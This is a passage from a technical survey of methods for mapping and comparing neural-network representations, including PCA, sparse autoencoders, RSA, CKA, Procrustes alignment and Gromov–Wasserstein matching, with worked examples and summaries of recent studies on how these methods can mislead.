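Suppose four sentences have the activation vectors (3, 0.5), (3, −0.5), (−3, 0.5) and (−3, −0.5), where the first coordinate represents whether a sentence is in English or French and the second whether it is true. The variance is 9 along the first axis and 0.25 along the second, so a one-dimensional map keeps 9/9.25, or 97.3%, of the total. The participation ratio is 1.06 and the stress is 0.014, half that of the best map of the four seasons. But the map puts each true sentence at the same point as a false one. The next layer can still separate them by multiplying the second coordinate by 2, which gives 1 for every true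 sentence and −1 for every false one.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, treats a direction's importance as the product of its variance and the output's sensitivity to changes along it. PCA measures only the variance.

### Simple features crowd out complex ones

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, studied which features take up the most variance in trained networks. In their first experiment, they trained a small network to answer two questions about lists of 32 inputs, each zero or one. The easy question was what value one particular input had, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The other inputs were irrelevant.

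The network learned to answer both questions perfectly, even for new lists, and computed both answers in the same way, as weighted sums from its last hidden layer. Yet the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature for only about 5% (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, *Representation biases*, 2025).

A two-dimensional PCA map of the layer shows two separate clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed in each. When the researchers kept only two principal components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but on the hard feature it was no better than chance until they kept at least four. Adding more easy features moved the hard feature into later components. t-SNE showed the hard feature somewhat better than PCA did when there was one easy feature, but not when there were many.

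The network does use both features. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the average activations with and without a feature, then added multiples of it to the network's activations or subtracted them. This could reverse every answer to one question without changing any answer to the other. Reversing the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change, as expected if those answers depend on a smaller difference in activations.

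Part of the gap arises because networks usually learn simple features first. Teaching the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Another part arises because a network can compute a complex feature in many ways. For example, it can check whether exactly one of two inputs is on by testing for either and ruling out both, or by testing for each input without the other. These methods produce different patterns of activity, which a single yes-or-no label for the feature doesn't fully describe. The gap disappeared when the researchers taught the hard feature first and also counted the variance from every combination of its four inputs.

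Rare features also took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. An auditor looking for something both rare and complicated may therefore find little sign of it on a map. The bias isn't universal. In one experiment, ResNet image classifiers represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour faster. In small networks, one common combination of training settings slightly favoured the hard feature.

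Regression can mislead in the same way as PCA. If a researcher predicts the activations from the easy feature alone, the regression explains more than half of the variance. Adding the hard feature explains about five percentage points more, although answering the hard question is half of what the network does. Lampinen and colleagues raise the same concern about models of the brain, which might predict most of its activity by matching only the simplest features.

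The error can be large in RSA. The distances between the four sentences have a correlation of 0.9999 with those in a network that represents only their language, and −0.49 with those in a network that represents only whether they are true. Similarly, a trained network that answered both questions looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy question and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Sometimes, networks trained on the same hard questions looked less like each other than like networks trained on easier questions about the same inputs. Cosine distance gave similar results.

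Rescaling every axis to the same variance would make both features visible in the four-sentence example, but in a real layer it would also amplify the noise. Lampinen and colleagues point out that, because the small network has only two outputs, all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer are irrelevant to its behaviour. Rescaling would give each irrelevant dimension the same weight as the two that matter.

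### Variance in language models

In the last layer of GPT-2, two directions have 90% of the variance. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that removing the variation along them, while keeping the average, made practically no difference to the model's predictions. Doing the opposite, and keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, raised the model's perplexity from 29.3 to 269. (Perplexity measures uncertainty about the next word. A value of 29 is like having to choose among 29 equally likely words.)

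Quemy also moved the activation vectors a small, fixed distance in different directions and measured how much the output probabilities changed. The average change was 0.12 for the eight directions with the most variance, 0.56 for eight random directions and 6.0 for eight directions chosen for their effect on the output. Salfati found a similar mismatch between variance and effect on the output in GPT-2's middle layers, where keeping only eight dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441.

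In the last layers of Pythia-70m and several Qwen models, by contrast, the variance is spread over many directions, and Quemy found that the directions with the most variance roughly match those with the most effect on the output. In Qwen's middle layers, however, a single direction has over 90% of the variance. Quemy reports no such concentration in any layer of Pythia-70m, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that one direction has 91 to 93% of the variance in layers 3 to 7 of Pythia-160M. The figure is only 4 to 5% in untrained copies, so the concentration develops during training.

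Choosing dimensions by their effect on the output helps, but many are still needed. With Quemy's best 32-dimensional summary of its last layer, made by a small neural network trained for this purpose, GPT-2 still had a perplexity of 78. All six models in the study needed 70 to 90% of their dimensions to stay within 5% of their original perplexity, largely because of rare words. About a third of GPT-2's predictions needed no more than eight dimensions, while 39% needed more than 128, and the latter group were more often predictions of rare words.

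How much a map can leave out also depends on what it is used to study. In GPT-2's middle layer, six coordinates were enough to predict most of the variation in the model's uncertainty about the next word. A low-dimensional map might therefore be enough to study uncertainty, even if it couldn't reproduce the predictions themselves.

Anthropic describes a related case in its Claude models, a group of representations it calls the J-space. These are smaller in magnitude than other representations and aren't involved in most of what the model does, such as writing fluently or recalling simple facts. But when the researchers prevented Claude from using them, it lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions.

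### Calculating with encrypted numbers

In the examples so far, the feature missing from the map is small but easy to read once you know where to look. But a system can calculate correctly even if its representations have no recognisable arrangement. Lampinen and colleagues show this using *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

A toy version works for adding numbers. To encrypt a number from 0 to 99, add a secret random number and keep the last two digits. With 61 and 88 as the secret numbers, 7 becomes 68 and 5 becomes 93. A computer without either secret number can add 68 and 93 to get 161, and keep the last two digits, 61. The owner then subtracts both secret numbers, adds 100 as needed until the result is between 0 and 99, and gets 12, the correct sum. Full schemes can do any calculation built from additions and multiplications.

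Because each number gets its own random secret, the distances between the encrypted numbers don't depend on the original numbers. A map of the encrypted numbers would look like noise, even though the computer adds perfectly. So a system may represent or use something even when a map shows no visible structure.

But trained networks may not be built this way. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and suggest that similar practical limits may push networks towards simpler representations. They also note that separate systems often end up with similar representations. This could be because efficient learning favours certain arrangements, but it could also be because the easiest features dominate the comparison.

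Successful interventions are further evidence that real maps can be informative. For example, moving Claude 3.5 Haiku's representation of the character count along its curve changed where the model broke lines. When Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, 2026) moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations between the average activations for different values of concepts such as colour and temperature, the output probabilities changed smoothly.

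The encryption example is therefore a poor guide to most trained networks. But successful interventions don't show that a map is complete. Researchers usually intervene on features they have already found with PCA, regression or clustering, so they may never test features that these methods miss. In the small network with two questions, steering the easy feature works perfectly but gives no information about the hard one. A strong intervention can also override other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same behaviour, so the mechanism under study looks like the only cause.

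Lampinen and colleagues recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking which parts the known features explain. In the small network, this would immediately show that something other than the easy feature must produce the hard answers. A language model's behaviour is much harder to describe completely because nobody can list everything it might do.

### What the chosen prompts never show

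Some features are missing from the distances even before anyone reduces the number of dimensions, because the items don't differ in them. If all four sentences in the first example had been true, truth would have contributed nothing to any distance.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, give an example from research on the retina. Early experiments used simple bars and grids as stimuli. Later experiments with more natural stimuli found neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background. Researchers could not have discovered what those neurons do by analyzing responses to bars and grids alone.

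Averaging by correct answer can also hide differences between prompts. For example, Llama's totals of 9 and 21 both lead to September, so averaging combines them.

For chat models, the prompts also need to cover different stages of a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) studies directions in activation space that separate factual from non-factual information. Information represented as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. This mainly affects information relevant to the conversation, while general information mostly stays where it was. Steering along the same direction can also have very different effects at different points in the conversation. An auditor who maps only isolated questions could therefore get the factual and non-factual labels backwards later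 in a conversation.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

One way to test a low-dimensional description is to run the model with only those few dimensions of its activations and check whether it behaves the same. Friedman and colleagues found that if the inputs are too familiar, this test can be misleading, making the few dimensions look like all that matters.

The researchers trained small language models on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. They took the vectors that the second layer's attention head compares, reduced them to a few dimensions with a method closely related to PCA, and ran the model with the reduced vectors.

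With four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers. Even with eight dimensions, it did poorly at 11 and 12 levels of nesting, where the original succeeded. The reduced vectors seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lose finer distinctions that the model needed for harder sequences.

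A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. In another test, Friedman and colleagues made the attention head use only the bracket with the highest score, instead of spreading its attention over several. The simplified model matched the original closely except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where it was slightly more accurate.

The researchers then trained larger, but still small, models to predict the next character in Java code. They reduced only one attention head at a time to 16 dimensions and checked how many of the original model's correct predictions stayed the same. For words that had appeared earlier in the same code, simplifying one head, which appeared to copy earlier text, left only 75% of these predictions unchanged in Java and as few as 61% in programming languages the model hadn't seen. The effect was smaller for spaces and common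 keywords, and there was no clear drop for Java code with deeper nesting than in training.

*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) gives a general reason for such failures by proving that no single simplified explanation of a model stays accurate for every mix of inputs. For example, an explanation that is wrong for 1% of inputs looks 99% accurate, but its accuracy falls to about 50% in a new setting where those inputs make up half of the total. The theorem doesn't show how likely such a setting is.

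*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that, in a toy network, a fixed description of the activations became steadily less faithful as the inputs moved away from those used to build it. A description that adapted to the new inputs stayed accurate, but adapting presumably requires some examples of those inputs, which an auditor may not have.

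*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes between preserving a model's behavior and predicting the results of new experiments. A model can still behave normally when researchers replace its activations with a simplified version, even if the simplified account doesn't correctly predict those results, including what happens inside the model.

### What sparse autoencoders keep and break up

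Sparse autoencoders avoid some of these problems. A researcher trains one on activations from a large amount of ordinary text, so it doesn't depend on a short list of chosen items. Its dictionary contains thousands of directions, called features, so it also doesn't have to fit everything into two dimensions.

Autoencoders still favour features with high variance, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, because they are trained to reconstruct the activations with a small squared error. Bhalla and colleagues studied only autoencoders that explained more than 85% of the variance. An autoencoder could meet that standard and still completely miss a feature with 5% of the variance.

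Curved shapes cause a different problem. An accurate reconstruction has to preserve the shape, but the autoencoder may divide it among many features. Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, distinguish three ways this can happen, which a ring of weekdays can illustrate:

- **Capture:** the same few features are active for every day, and their strengths give the position on the ring.
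- **Shattering:** different days have different features, with hardly any overlap.
- **Dilution:** many features each cover part of the ring and overlap, but no small group covers all of it.

The first test used artificial data made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips. The autoencoders captured the shapes best with about four features at a time. Fewer features led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

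They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. On average, reconstructing a shape took many more features than the number of dimensions it occupied, which is the pattern of dilution. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account of the work, describes one feature that responds to cold weather and another that responds to extreme heat. Those labels are reasonable, but neither feature alone shows that the model arranges temperatures along a curve. A PCA map of the same activations shows the curve directly.

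In other cases, the features show something that a map could easily miss. Among their features for calendar years, many autoencoders had some that responded to the last digit, and so were active for every tenth year, and others that reflected the decade. The repeating last digit would be hard to see on a map that shows the years as a single smooth curve.

Bhalla and colleagues tried to automatically group the features that cover different parts of one shape. They looked for features that tend to be active together, or to exclude each other, after allowing for the activity of all the other features. Engels and colleagues had grouped features that point in similar directions, but features that cover different parts of one shape may point in quite different directions. In a small test with three features each for colours, weekdays and temperatures, Bhalla and colleagues' method separated the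 three concepts much better than comparing directions did.

When the researchers applied the method to a whole autoencoder, they recovered known shapes, such as those for temperature and colour, and found a new one that seems to represent uncertainty in scientific measurements. But many features respond to more than one concept, which makes the groups unreliable. The researchers regard the method as a workaround until there are autoencoders designed to find curved shapes.

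## Comparing networks that have no common axes

Subtracting a model's activation vectors from its predecessor's doesn't show whether the two models arrange the items in the same way, because separately trained networks have no *shared frame*, a set of axes with the same meaning in both. One layer may have 4,096 units and the other 8,192, and even in layers of equal width the units don't correspond. Researchers therefore either compare quantities that don't depend on the axes, such as distances between items, or first rotate one network's vectors to fit the other's.

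### An objection from philosophy

Philosophers debated this problem before most engineers needed to solve it. In 1989 Paul Churchland proposed that positions in a network's activation space capture meaning, with similar concepts at nearby points. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore called this view *state-space semantics* and attacked it in 1992. They objected that concepts can be compared this way only if they are in the same space. Two people's spaces are the same only if their dimensions mean the same thing, and sameness of meaning was what Churchland needed to explain.

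Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't need to match, because two points in different spaces represent the same thing if they have the same distances to the other points in their spaces. They accept that each meaning then depends on its relations to all the others, but they think it is possible to find out whether two people's relations are alike. They measure this by correlating the distances in one space with those in the other, which is essentially the method that was named RSA ten years later.

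They tried it on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. To imitate species with different senses, they supplied the same light measurements in three codes: 12 decimal numbers, 96 binary digits, or bumps of activity spread over several inputs. A fourth code gave only the sample's number in a list sorted by colour. For each code, they trained five networks with three hidden units, each starting from different random weights.

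Hidden-layer distances correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same code and above 0.8 between networks with different light codes. However, the three light codes were less different than they look, because their input distances already correlated at nearly 1 between two of the codes and at about 0.6 between either of those and the binary code. The list numbers are a better test because their input distances had almost no correlation with those of the light codes. Hidden-layer distances in networks trained on the list numbers correlated somewhat less with those in the other networks.

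In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with only one or two failed to learn the task. The remaining networks of different sizes with the same input code had a mean correlation of 0.934, although their hidden-layer distances correlated only weakly with the input distances (0.23 for light measurements and 0.33 for list numbers). But networks trained on light and networks trained on list numbers now correlated at only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attribute to shorter training. The evidence for agreement is therefore good across network sizes and mixed across very different input codes. Some of the agreement also follows from the task, because any network that learns to separate five colours is likely to put samples of the same colour closer together than samples of different colours, and this alone raises the correlation.

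### A triangle and its rotated copy

Suppose a layer with two units produces the activation vectors (3, 0), (−1, 2) and (−2, −2) for items A, B and C, and a layer in another network produces (0, 3), (−2, −1) and (2, −2) for the same items. The layers seem unrelated when compared unit by unit. The correlation is −0.19 between their first units and 0.19 between their second units, and the squared differences between their coordinates add up to 44, the same as the sum of the squared lengths of all six vectors. But the distances between items are the same in both layers, at 4.47 for A and B, 5.39 for A and C, and 4.12 for B and C.

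*Orthogonal Procrustes alignment* finds the rotation or reflection that brings the second set of points closest to the first. Let X and Y be the two tables of centred activation vectors, with one row per item, and let ‖X‖² be the sum of the squared entries of X. We want the rotation or reflection Q that makes ‖X − YQ‖² as small as possible. Multiplying out gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(XᵀYQ)

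where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on Q. A *singular value decomposition* writes XᵀY as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ has non-negative numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The trace then equals the sum of each σₖ times the *k*th diagonal entry of VᵀQU. That product is itself a rotation or reflection, so none of its entries can exceed 1. Choosing Q = VUᵀ makes all its diagonal entries exactly 1, which is the best possible result, and leaves a residual of ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σσₖ.

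For the triangle, XᵀY has the rows (−2, 14) and (−8, 2), and its singular values are 14.6 and 7.4, which add up to 22. Since ‖X‖² and ‖Y‖² are also 22, the residual is 22 + 22 − 44 = 0. The best Q turns the second triangle back by ninety degrees, and the points coincide. If one network has more units than the other, researchers can give the narrower one extra coordinates that are always zero, which doesn't change any distance. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) does this.

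The common measures of agreement between networks use either the distances or these singular values:

| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Correlation between the two distance matrices, or between the ranks of their entries | For Euclidean distances, any shift, rotation, reflection or overall change of scale; with ranks, also any change that keeps the distances in order |
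| Linear CKA | Σσₖ² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Shift, rotation, reflection and overall scale |
| Procrustes residual | ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2Σσₖ | Shift, rotation and reflection |
| Shape distance | arccos(Σσₖ / (‖X‖ ‖Y‖)) | Shift, rotation, reflection and overall scale |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Average share of an item's *k* nearest neighbours that are the same in both networks | Everything except which items are neighbours |

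In 2019 Kornblith and colleagues proposed comparing networks with *centred kernel alignment* (CKA), the normalised overlap of the two networks' centred Gram matrices. Multiplying matching entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ and summing the products gives Σσₖ², the numerator in the table. *Shape distance* scales both sets of points to the same overall size, aligns them, and measures the remaining difference as an angle. In 2021 Williams and colleagues developed a family of such distances for neural networks. These distances obey the triangle inequality, so one can use them for clustering, regression and maps.

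All five measures give perfect agreement for the triangle, but their scores differ for networks that match only in part. One example is the network whose vectors for the four sentences mostly reflected language and only slightly reflected truth. Comparing it with a network that represents language alone gives a CKA of 0.9996, so the missing feature barely affects the score. The shape distance is 9.5 degrees, while the CKA score converted to an angle in the same way is 1.6 degrees. CKA is less sensitive than the shape distance to features with little variance because it squares the singular values, which gives the large ones even more weight.

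None of the measures depends on which units carry the information. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) splits the units of a single layer into two random halves, computes a distance matrix from each half, and correlates the two matrices. In one demonstration this correlation was 0.903. Rotating the same vectors onto their principal axes reduced it to almost zero, although CKA between the original and rotated vectors was exactly 1. Two layers with identical distance matrices can therefore respond differently to interventions on a selection of units, such as switching some off.

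A match between two networks' distances also doesn't show how each network produced them. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrongly inferring mechanisms from RSA scores could explain why comparisons of deep networks with primate vision have had contradictory results.

### Maps with one point per network

The shape distances between networks form a distance matrix, so MDS can draw a map in which each point is a whole network. *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations* (He, Williams and Harvey, 2026) uses such maps to study *data augmentation*, which means training on altered copies of the data, such as rotated or noisy pictures. The researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with different types and strengths of augmentation. They gave every network the same 10,000 unaltered test pictures and computed the shape distance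 between every two networks at a given layer. They then used MDS to place the networks in 200 dimensions and plotted the leading principal components.

Networks trained with different amounts of noise lined up along a smooth curve in order of noise level. When the noise covered only a square patch, and both its strength and the patch's size varied, the networks formed an ordered surface. The order disappeared when He and colleagues skipped the rotation step, even though the networks had the same design and started from the same random weights. So a modest change in training can leave two networks without common axes. The bend in the curve may mean little, because a shape distance can't exceed 90 degrees, and distance measures that level off tend to bend a straight line into an arch.

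A linear regression on the aligned activations confirmed the order seen in the plots. It could predict how much noise a network was exposed to during training, even though the regression was not fitted to that network.

He and colleagues also compared these changes with the effect of chance. They measured how far augmentation moved a network when its random starting weights stayed the same, and how far apart two networks with different starting weights ended up under the same augmentation. The two distances separated at a noise level of about 0.2. Below that level, adding noise changed the representation about as much as changing the starting weights did. An auditor comparing a model with its successor needs the same baseline, because two training runs of the same recipe already differ.

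They then measured the angles between the paths from the network trained without augmentation towards the networks trained with each of eight types of augmentation. The angles were roughly 60 to 81 degrees. Two random directions in a space with about a million dimensions are almost exactly perpendicular, so He and colleagues suggest that the smaller angles could reflect a real similarity between the augmentations.

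But 90 degrees may be the wrong baseline, because all the paths start at the same network, which has random deviations of its own. Three networks that differed only by independent random deviations of equal size would form an equilateral triangle in so many dimensions, with 60-degree angles. Angles between 60 and 90 degrees could therefore arise without any similarity between the augmentations. A fairer baseline would use networks that differ only in their random seeds.

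The angles are still related to behaviour. When He and colleagues averaged the predictions of networks trained with two types of augmentation, accuracy tended to improve more for pairs with wider angles.

Aligning the networks also shows which pictures moved. After training with colour removed from 3% of pictures, the pictures that moved most in an early layer tended to share simple features, such as bright background colours and diagonal edges. In the last hidden layer there was no obvious pattern. Shape distances take a lot of computing for wide layers, so the researchers reduced any layer with more than 1,000 coordinates to its first 1,000 principal components, which kept at least 75% of the variance. The method could therefore miss a feature that the network uses but that accounts for little of the variance.

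### Are networks converging?

The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable, even when some are trained on pictures and others on text, because all of them approach the same statistical model of reality. One piece of evidence was that scores such as CKA between vision and language models rose with model size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that such scores rise with size even when the representations are unrelated.

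One cause is width. A limited number of random points in a space with many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart. Their Gram matrix then has large entries on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and so does the Gram matrix of any other such set of points. CKA counts the matching diagonals as agreement. For two sets of independent noise with *n* items and *d* units each, it comes out at roughly

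*d* / (*n* + *d*)

With 1,024 items, the baseline is 0.16 for 192 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units. Real activations vary mainly along fewer directions, so the participation ratio replaces *d*. At a participation ratio of 50, the baseline is only about 0.05, so the size of the problem depends on how the network's activations vary as well as on its width.

Width also affects CKA between networks that do share something. Gröger and colleagues prove that if two representations have a common signal and the rest is independent noise, CKA approaches 1 as the width grows with the number of items fixed, however small the common signal is. RSA leaves out the diagonal of the distance matrix, and its average over shuffled labels is zero. For mutual nearest neighbours, the chance level with *k* neighbours among *n* items is *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, or about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items.

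The other cause is depth. Nobody knows which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers often compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance results will usually be higher than the highest of 50. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, so both causes raise their scores.

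Gröger and colleagues correct for both with a permutation test that repeats the whole analysis:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the items in one model, so that a picture of a cat may now go with a caption about a bridge. Use the same shuffle in every layer, and find the highest score again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the scores exceed.
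4. If the real score *s* is above τ, report (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise report zero.

A score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 therefore becomes 0.20, while a perfect score stays at 1. Shuffling before taking the maximum matters because, in simulations with pure noise, correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the highest still produced scores that rose with depth.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using the same 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia that Huh and colleagues had used. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the language models' capability and their agreement with vision models.

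| Measure | Correlation with capability before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

After calibration, the agreement about neighbours remained, but the trend in measures that use all the distances mostly disappeared. Results for video models were similar, although only the larger ones showed rising agreement about neighbours. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items, and this showed no agreement after calibration. Capable models increasingly agree on which items are close to each other, but apparently not on how close they are. The researchers call this weaker claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*.

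The calibration is a strong reason not to infer convergence from raw CKA scores, but it is weaker evidence that the overall arrangements don't converge at all. Correlations of 0.45 and 0.39 are well above zero, and if noise alone can bring a score close to its maximum, a real effect can raise it only slightly further. Gröger and colleagues say that they report whether there is evidence of convergence and don't claim to settle the matter. Agreement about neighbours might also be fairly coarse, since the ten nearest neighbours of a bird among 1,024 assorted pictures may simply be the other birds.

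The result means that t-SNE or UMAP maps of two models could look alike even if their MDS maps don't, since t-SNE and UMAP preserve only which points are neighbours.

How much networks differ also depends on the picture. Hosseini and colleagues took four large vision models trained on different tasks and aligned their representations of the same 1,024 pictures using *generalised Procrustes analysis*. This method searches for a consensus configuration and a rotation for each network that together minimise the total squared distance from the consensus. The distance that remains for a single picture shows how much the networks differ on it, and the researchers ranked the pictures by this distance, from smallest to largest.

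Vision and language models agreed up to twice as well on the least disputed pictures as on the most disputed or on random ones. Removing the most disputed quarter of the pictures raised the agreement for every pair of models, and removing the least disputed quarter lowered it. Both sets had 768 pictures, so a different chance level can't explain the result. Disagreement among three of the vision models also predicted how far the fourth was from their consensus, but only moderately, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43. Hosseini and colleagues don't yet know what the least disputed pictures have in common, but their results show that a single figure for the agreement between two models depends on the choice of pictures as well as on the models.

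### When nobody knows which item is which

All these comparisons require knowing which row of one table matches which row of the other. Laakso and Cottrell labelled each point with the colour sample that produced it. Sometimes there are no such labels, as with two collections of vectors from different texts, or a researcher leaves them out to test whether the distances alone are enough to identify the items.

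*Gromov–Wasserstein matching* uses only the two distance matrices. Let D contain the distances in one system and D′ those in the other. The method looks for a table T, in which Tᵢₖ is the share of item *i* that it matches to item *k*, that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Tᵢₖ Tⱼₗ

The sum runs over all *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*, and every row and column of T must add up to 1/*n*, so that each item counts equally. If *i* is matched with *k* and *j* with *l*, the distance between *i* and *j* should be close to the distance between *k* and *l*. The formula doesn't contain coordinates or names.

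There are six ways to pair the three items in the triangle with those in its rotated copy. All three distances are different, so only the correct pairing matches them exactly. A symmetrical shape has more than one perfect pairing. Suppose two networks both arrange the weekdays at seven equal intervals around a circle. Monday in the first network can be paired with any of the seven days in the second. Tuesday must then be paired with one of that day's two neighbours, which fixes the other five pairs. Of the 5,040 possible pairings, 7 × 2 = 14 fit perfectly, and only one of them is correct. More data or a better algorithm can't identify it, because all 14 fit the distances equally well.

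Circles in real networks are less regular. The weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, are unevenly spaced. Uneven spacing can identify the days, but only if it is the same in both networks. If the only irregularity were a wider gap between Sunday and Monday, two perfect matchings would remain: the right one and its mirror image, which swaps Monday with Sunday, Tuesday with Saturday, and Wednesday with Friday. If twenty categories are all equally far apart, all 20! matchings fit equally well. Distances from a classifier that separates nearly everything are almost equal in this way.

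Colours are better suited to the method because their similarities are uneven. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures of humans and large language models* (Kawakita and colleagues, 2024) compared people's similarity ratings of 93 colours with ratings from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It matched the human and model ratings without labels, then used the labels to check the result. The ratings of people with typical colour vision aligned well with GPT-4's and less well with GPT-3.5's.

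This is a harder test than a correlation between distance matrices, which can be high just because both systems keep reds apart from blues. But it compares answers, which may not reflect how the model's activations are arranged. A text model may also work out similarities from what people have written about colours or from the numbers in a colour code, so a successful match isn't evidence that the model has anything like colour vision.

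The search can also fail because the function it minimizes has many local minima. Researchers therefore run the method from many starting points, but for large sets they still can't be sure they have found the best matching.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, worked with much larger collections. They translated between the vectors of different text-embedding models without any pairs of vectors for the same text. Their system, vec2vec, learns to convert one model's vectors into vectors that a separate network can't distinguish from the other model's own. It is also trained to recover each original vector after translating it to the other model's space and back, and to preserve the similarities between texts. In the best cases, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the true ones, and the system matched more than 8,000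 shuffled vectors without an error.

Vec2vec raises a security concern because someone who steals a database of text vectors from an unknown model could translate them into the space of a familiar one and infer things about the original documents. The result is limited as evidence about representations. The method needs large numbers of vectors from both models, its training is unstable, and it works better for some pairs of models than for others. The models also learned from broadly similar text, so their agreement may come from the data. Finally, vec2vec's translation can bend and stretch the space, so it can succeed without the two models having the same distances. Its success is therefore compatible with the finding that models agree mainly about neighbours.

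## Why networks that do the same job can have different distances

Rotating a network's vectors can leave its output the same, and it doesn't affect the network's scores on RSA, CKA or Procrustes alignment. Other changes can also leave the output the same but alter the distances between items, so two networks with identical outputs can have very different maps.

### Stretching an axis

The toy layer's vectors for three items are (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 4), with distances of 3, 4 and 5. If the next layer computes 2*x* + *y* from each vector, the results are 0, 6 and 10. Multiplying every first coordinate by three and changing the next layer's sum to (2/3)*x* + *y* gives the same results, but the vectors become (0, 0), (9, 0) and (9, 4). The second item was closer to the first (a distance of 3) than to the third (4), and is now closer to the third (still 4) than to the first (9). The cosine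 similarity between the second and third vectors also rises from 0.60 to 0.91.

Any linear map D that has an inverse works the same way. If a layer's vectors **h** become D**h** and the next layer's weights W become WD⁻¹, their product is still W**h**. The inner product of two vectors **u** and **v** becomes **u**ᵀDᵀD**v**, which equals the original for every pair only if D is a rotation or reflection.

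Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, applied such maps to the hidden vectors of two trained image classifiers and adjusted the final weights to compensate. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarities changed by 0.13 on average. Each picture's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change had an average overlap of 0.72, measured as the number of pictures in both lists divided by the number in at least one. This corresponds to about 8.4 shared neighbours out of ten, so about 16% of neighbours changed, rather than the 28% or so that Cain reports. A second network, trained on photographs, had almost the same overlap.

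Some statistics change much less. *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026) tracks the hidden layers of ten small networks during training and compares the length of each layer's path with the direct distance between the path's ends. Rescaling each unit by a factor between 0.5 and 2, and adjusting the output weights to compensate, shortened the path by 5% and the direct distance by 7%, but changed the ratio between them by only 2.4%.

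Invertible linear maps can rearrange a small set of items almost freely. A linear map can place the average vectors of the twelve months on any shape, and an invertible one can bring them as close as you like to a circle or a line. If every invertible linear map only changes how the network is described, the distances between the months don't describe what the network computes.

One possible remedy is whitening, which equalises the variation in every direction. Cain treats it as a way of choosing one standard version from all the linearly related ones, and it gives them all the same distances. But if the researcher estimates the variation from the twelve months alone, whitening puts every month at the same distance from every other, however they were arranged before.

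### Where the architecture limits the freedom

At some points in a network, only some linear maps can be built into the weights without changing the output, because the network applies nonlinear functions between its weighted sums. One such function is the *ReLU*, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Tripling the weights that lead into a ReLU unit triples its activation, and the next layer can divide by three. But a rotation that mixes units before the ReLU changes which numbers are negative, and the next layer usually can't undo that. So the only changes to such a layer that can keep the output exactly the same are usually swapping units and rescaling each one separately. Cain transformed vectors that the layer had already produced, so some of the results may be vectors that no layer of the same design could produce.

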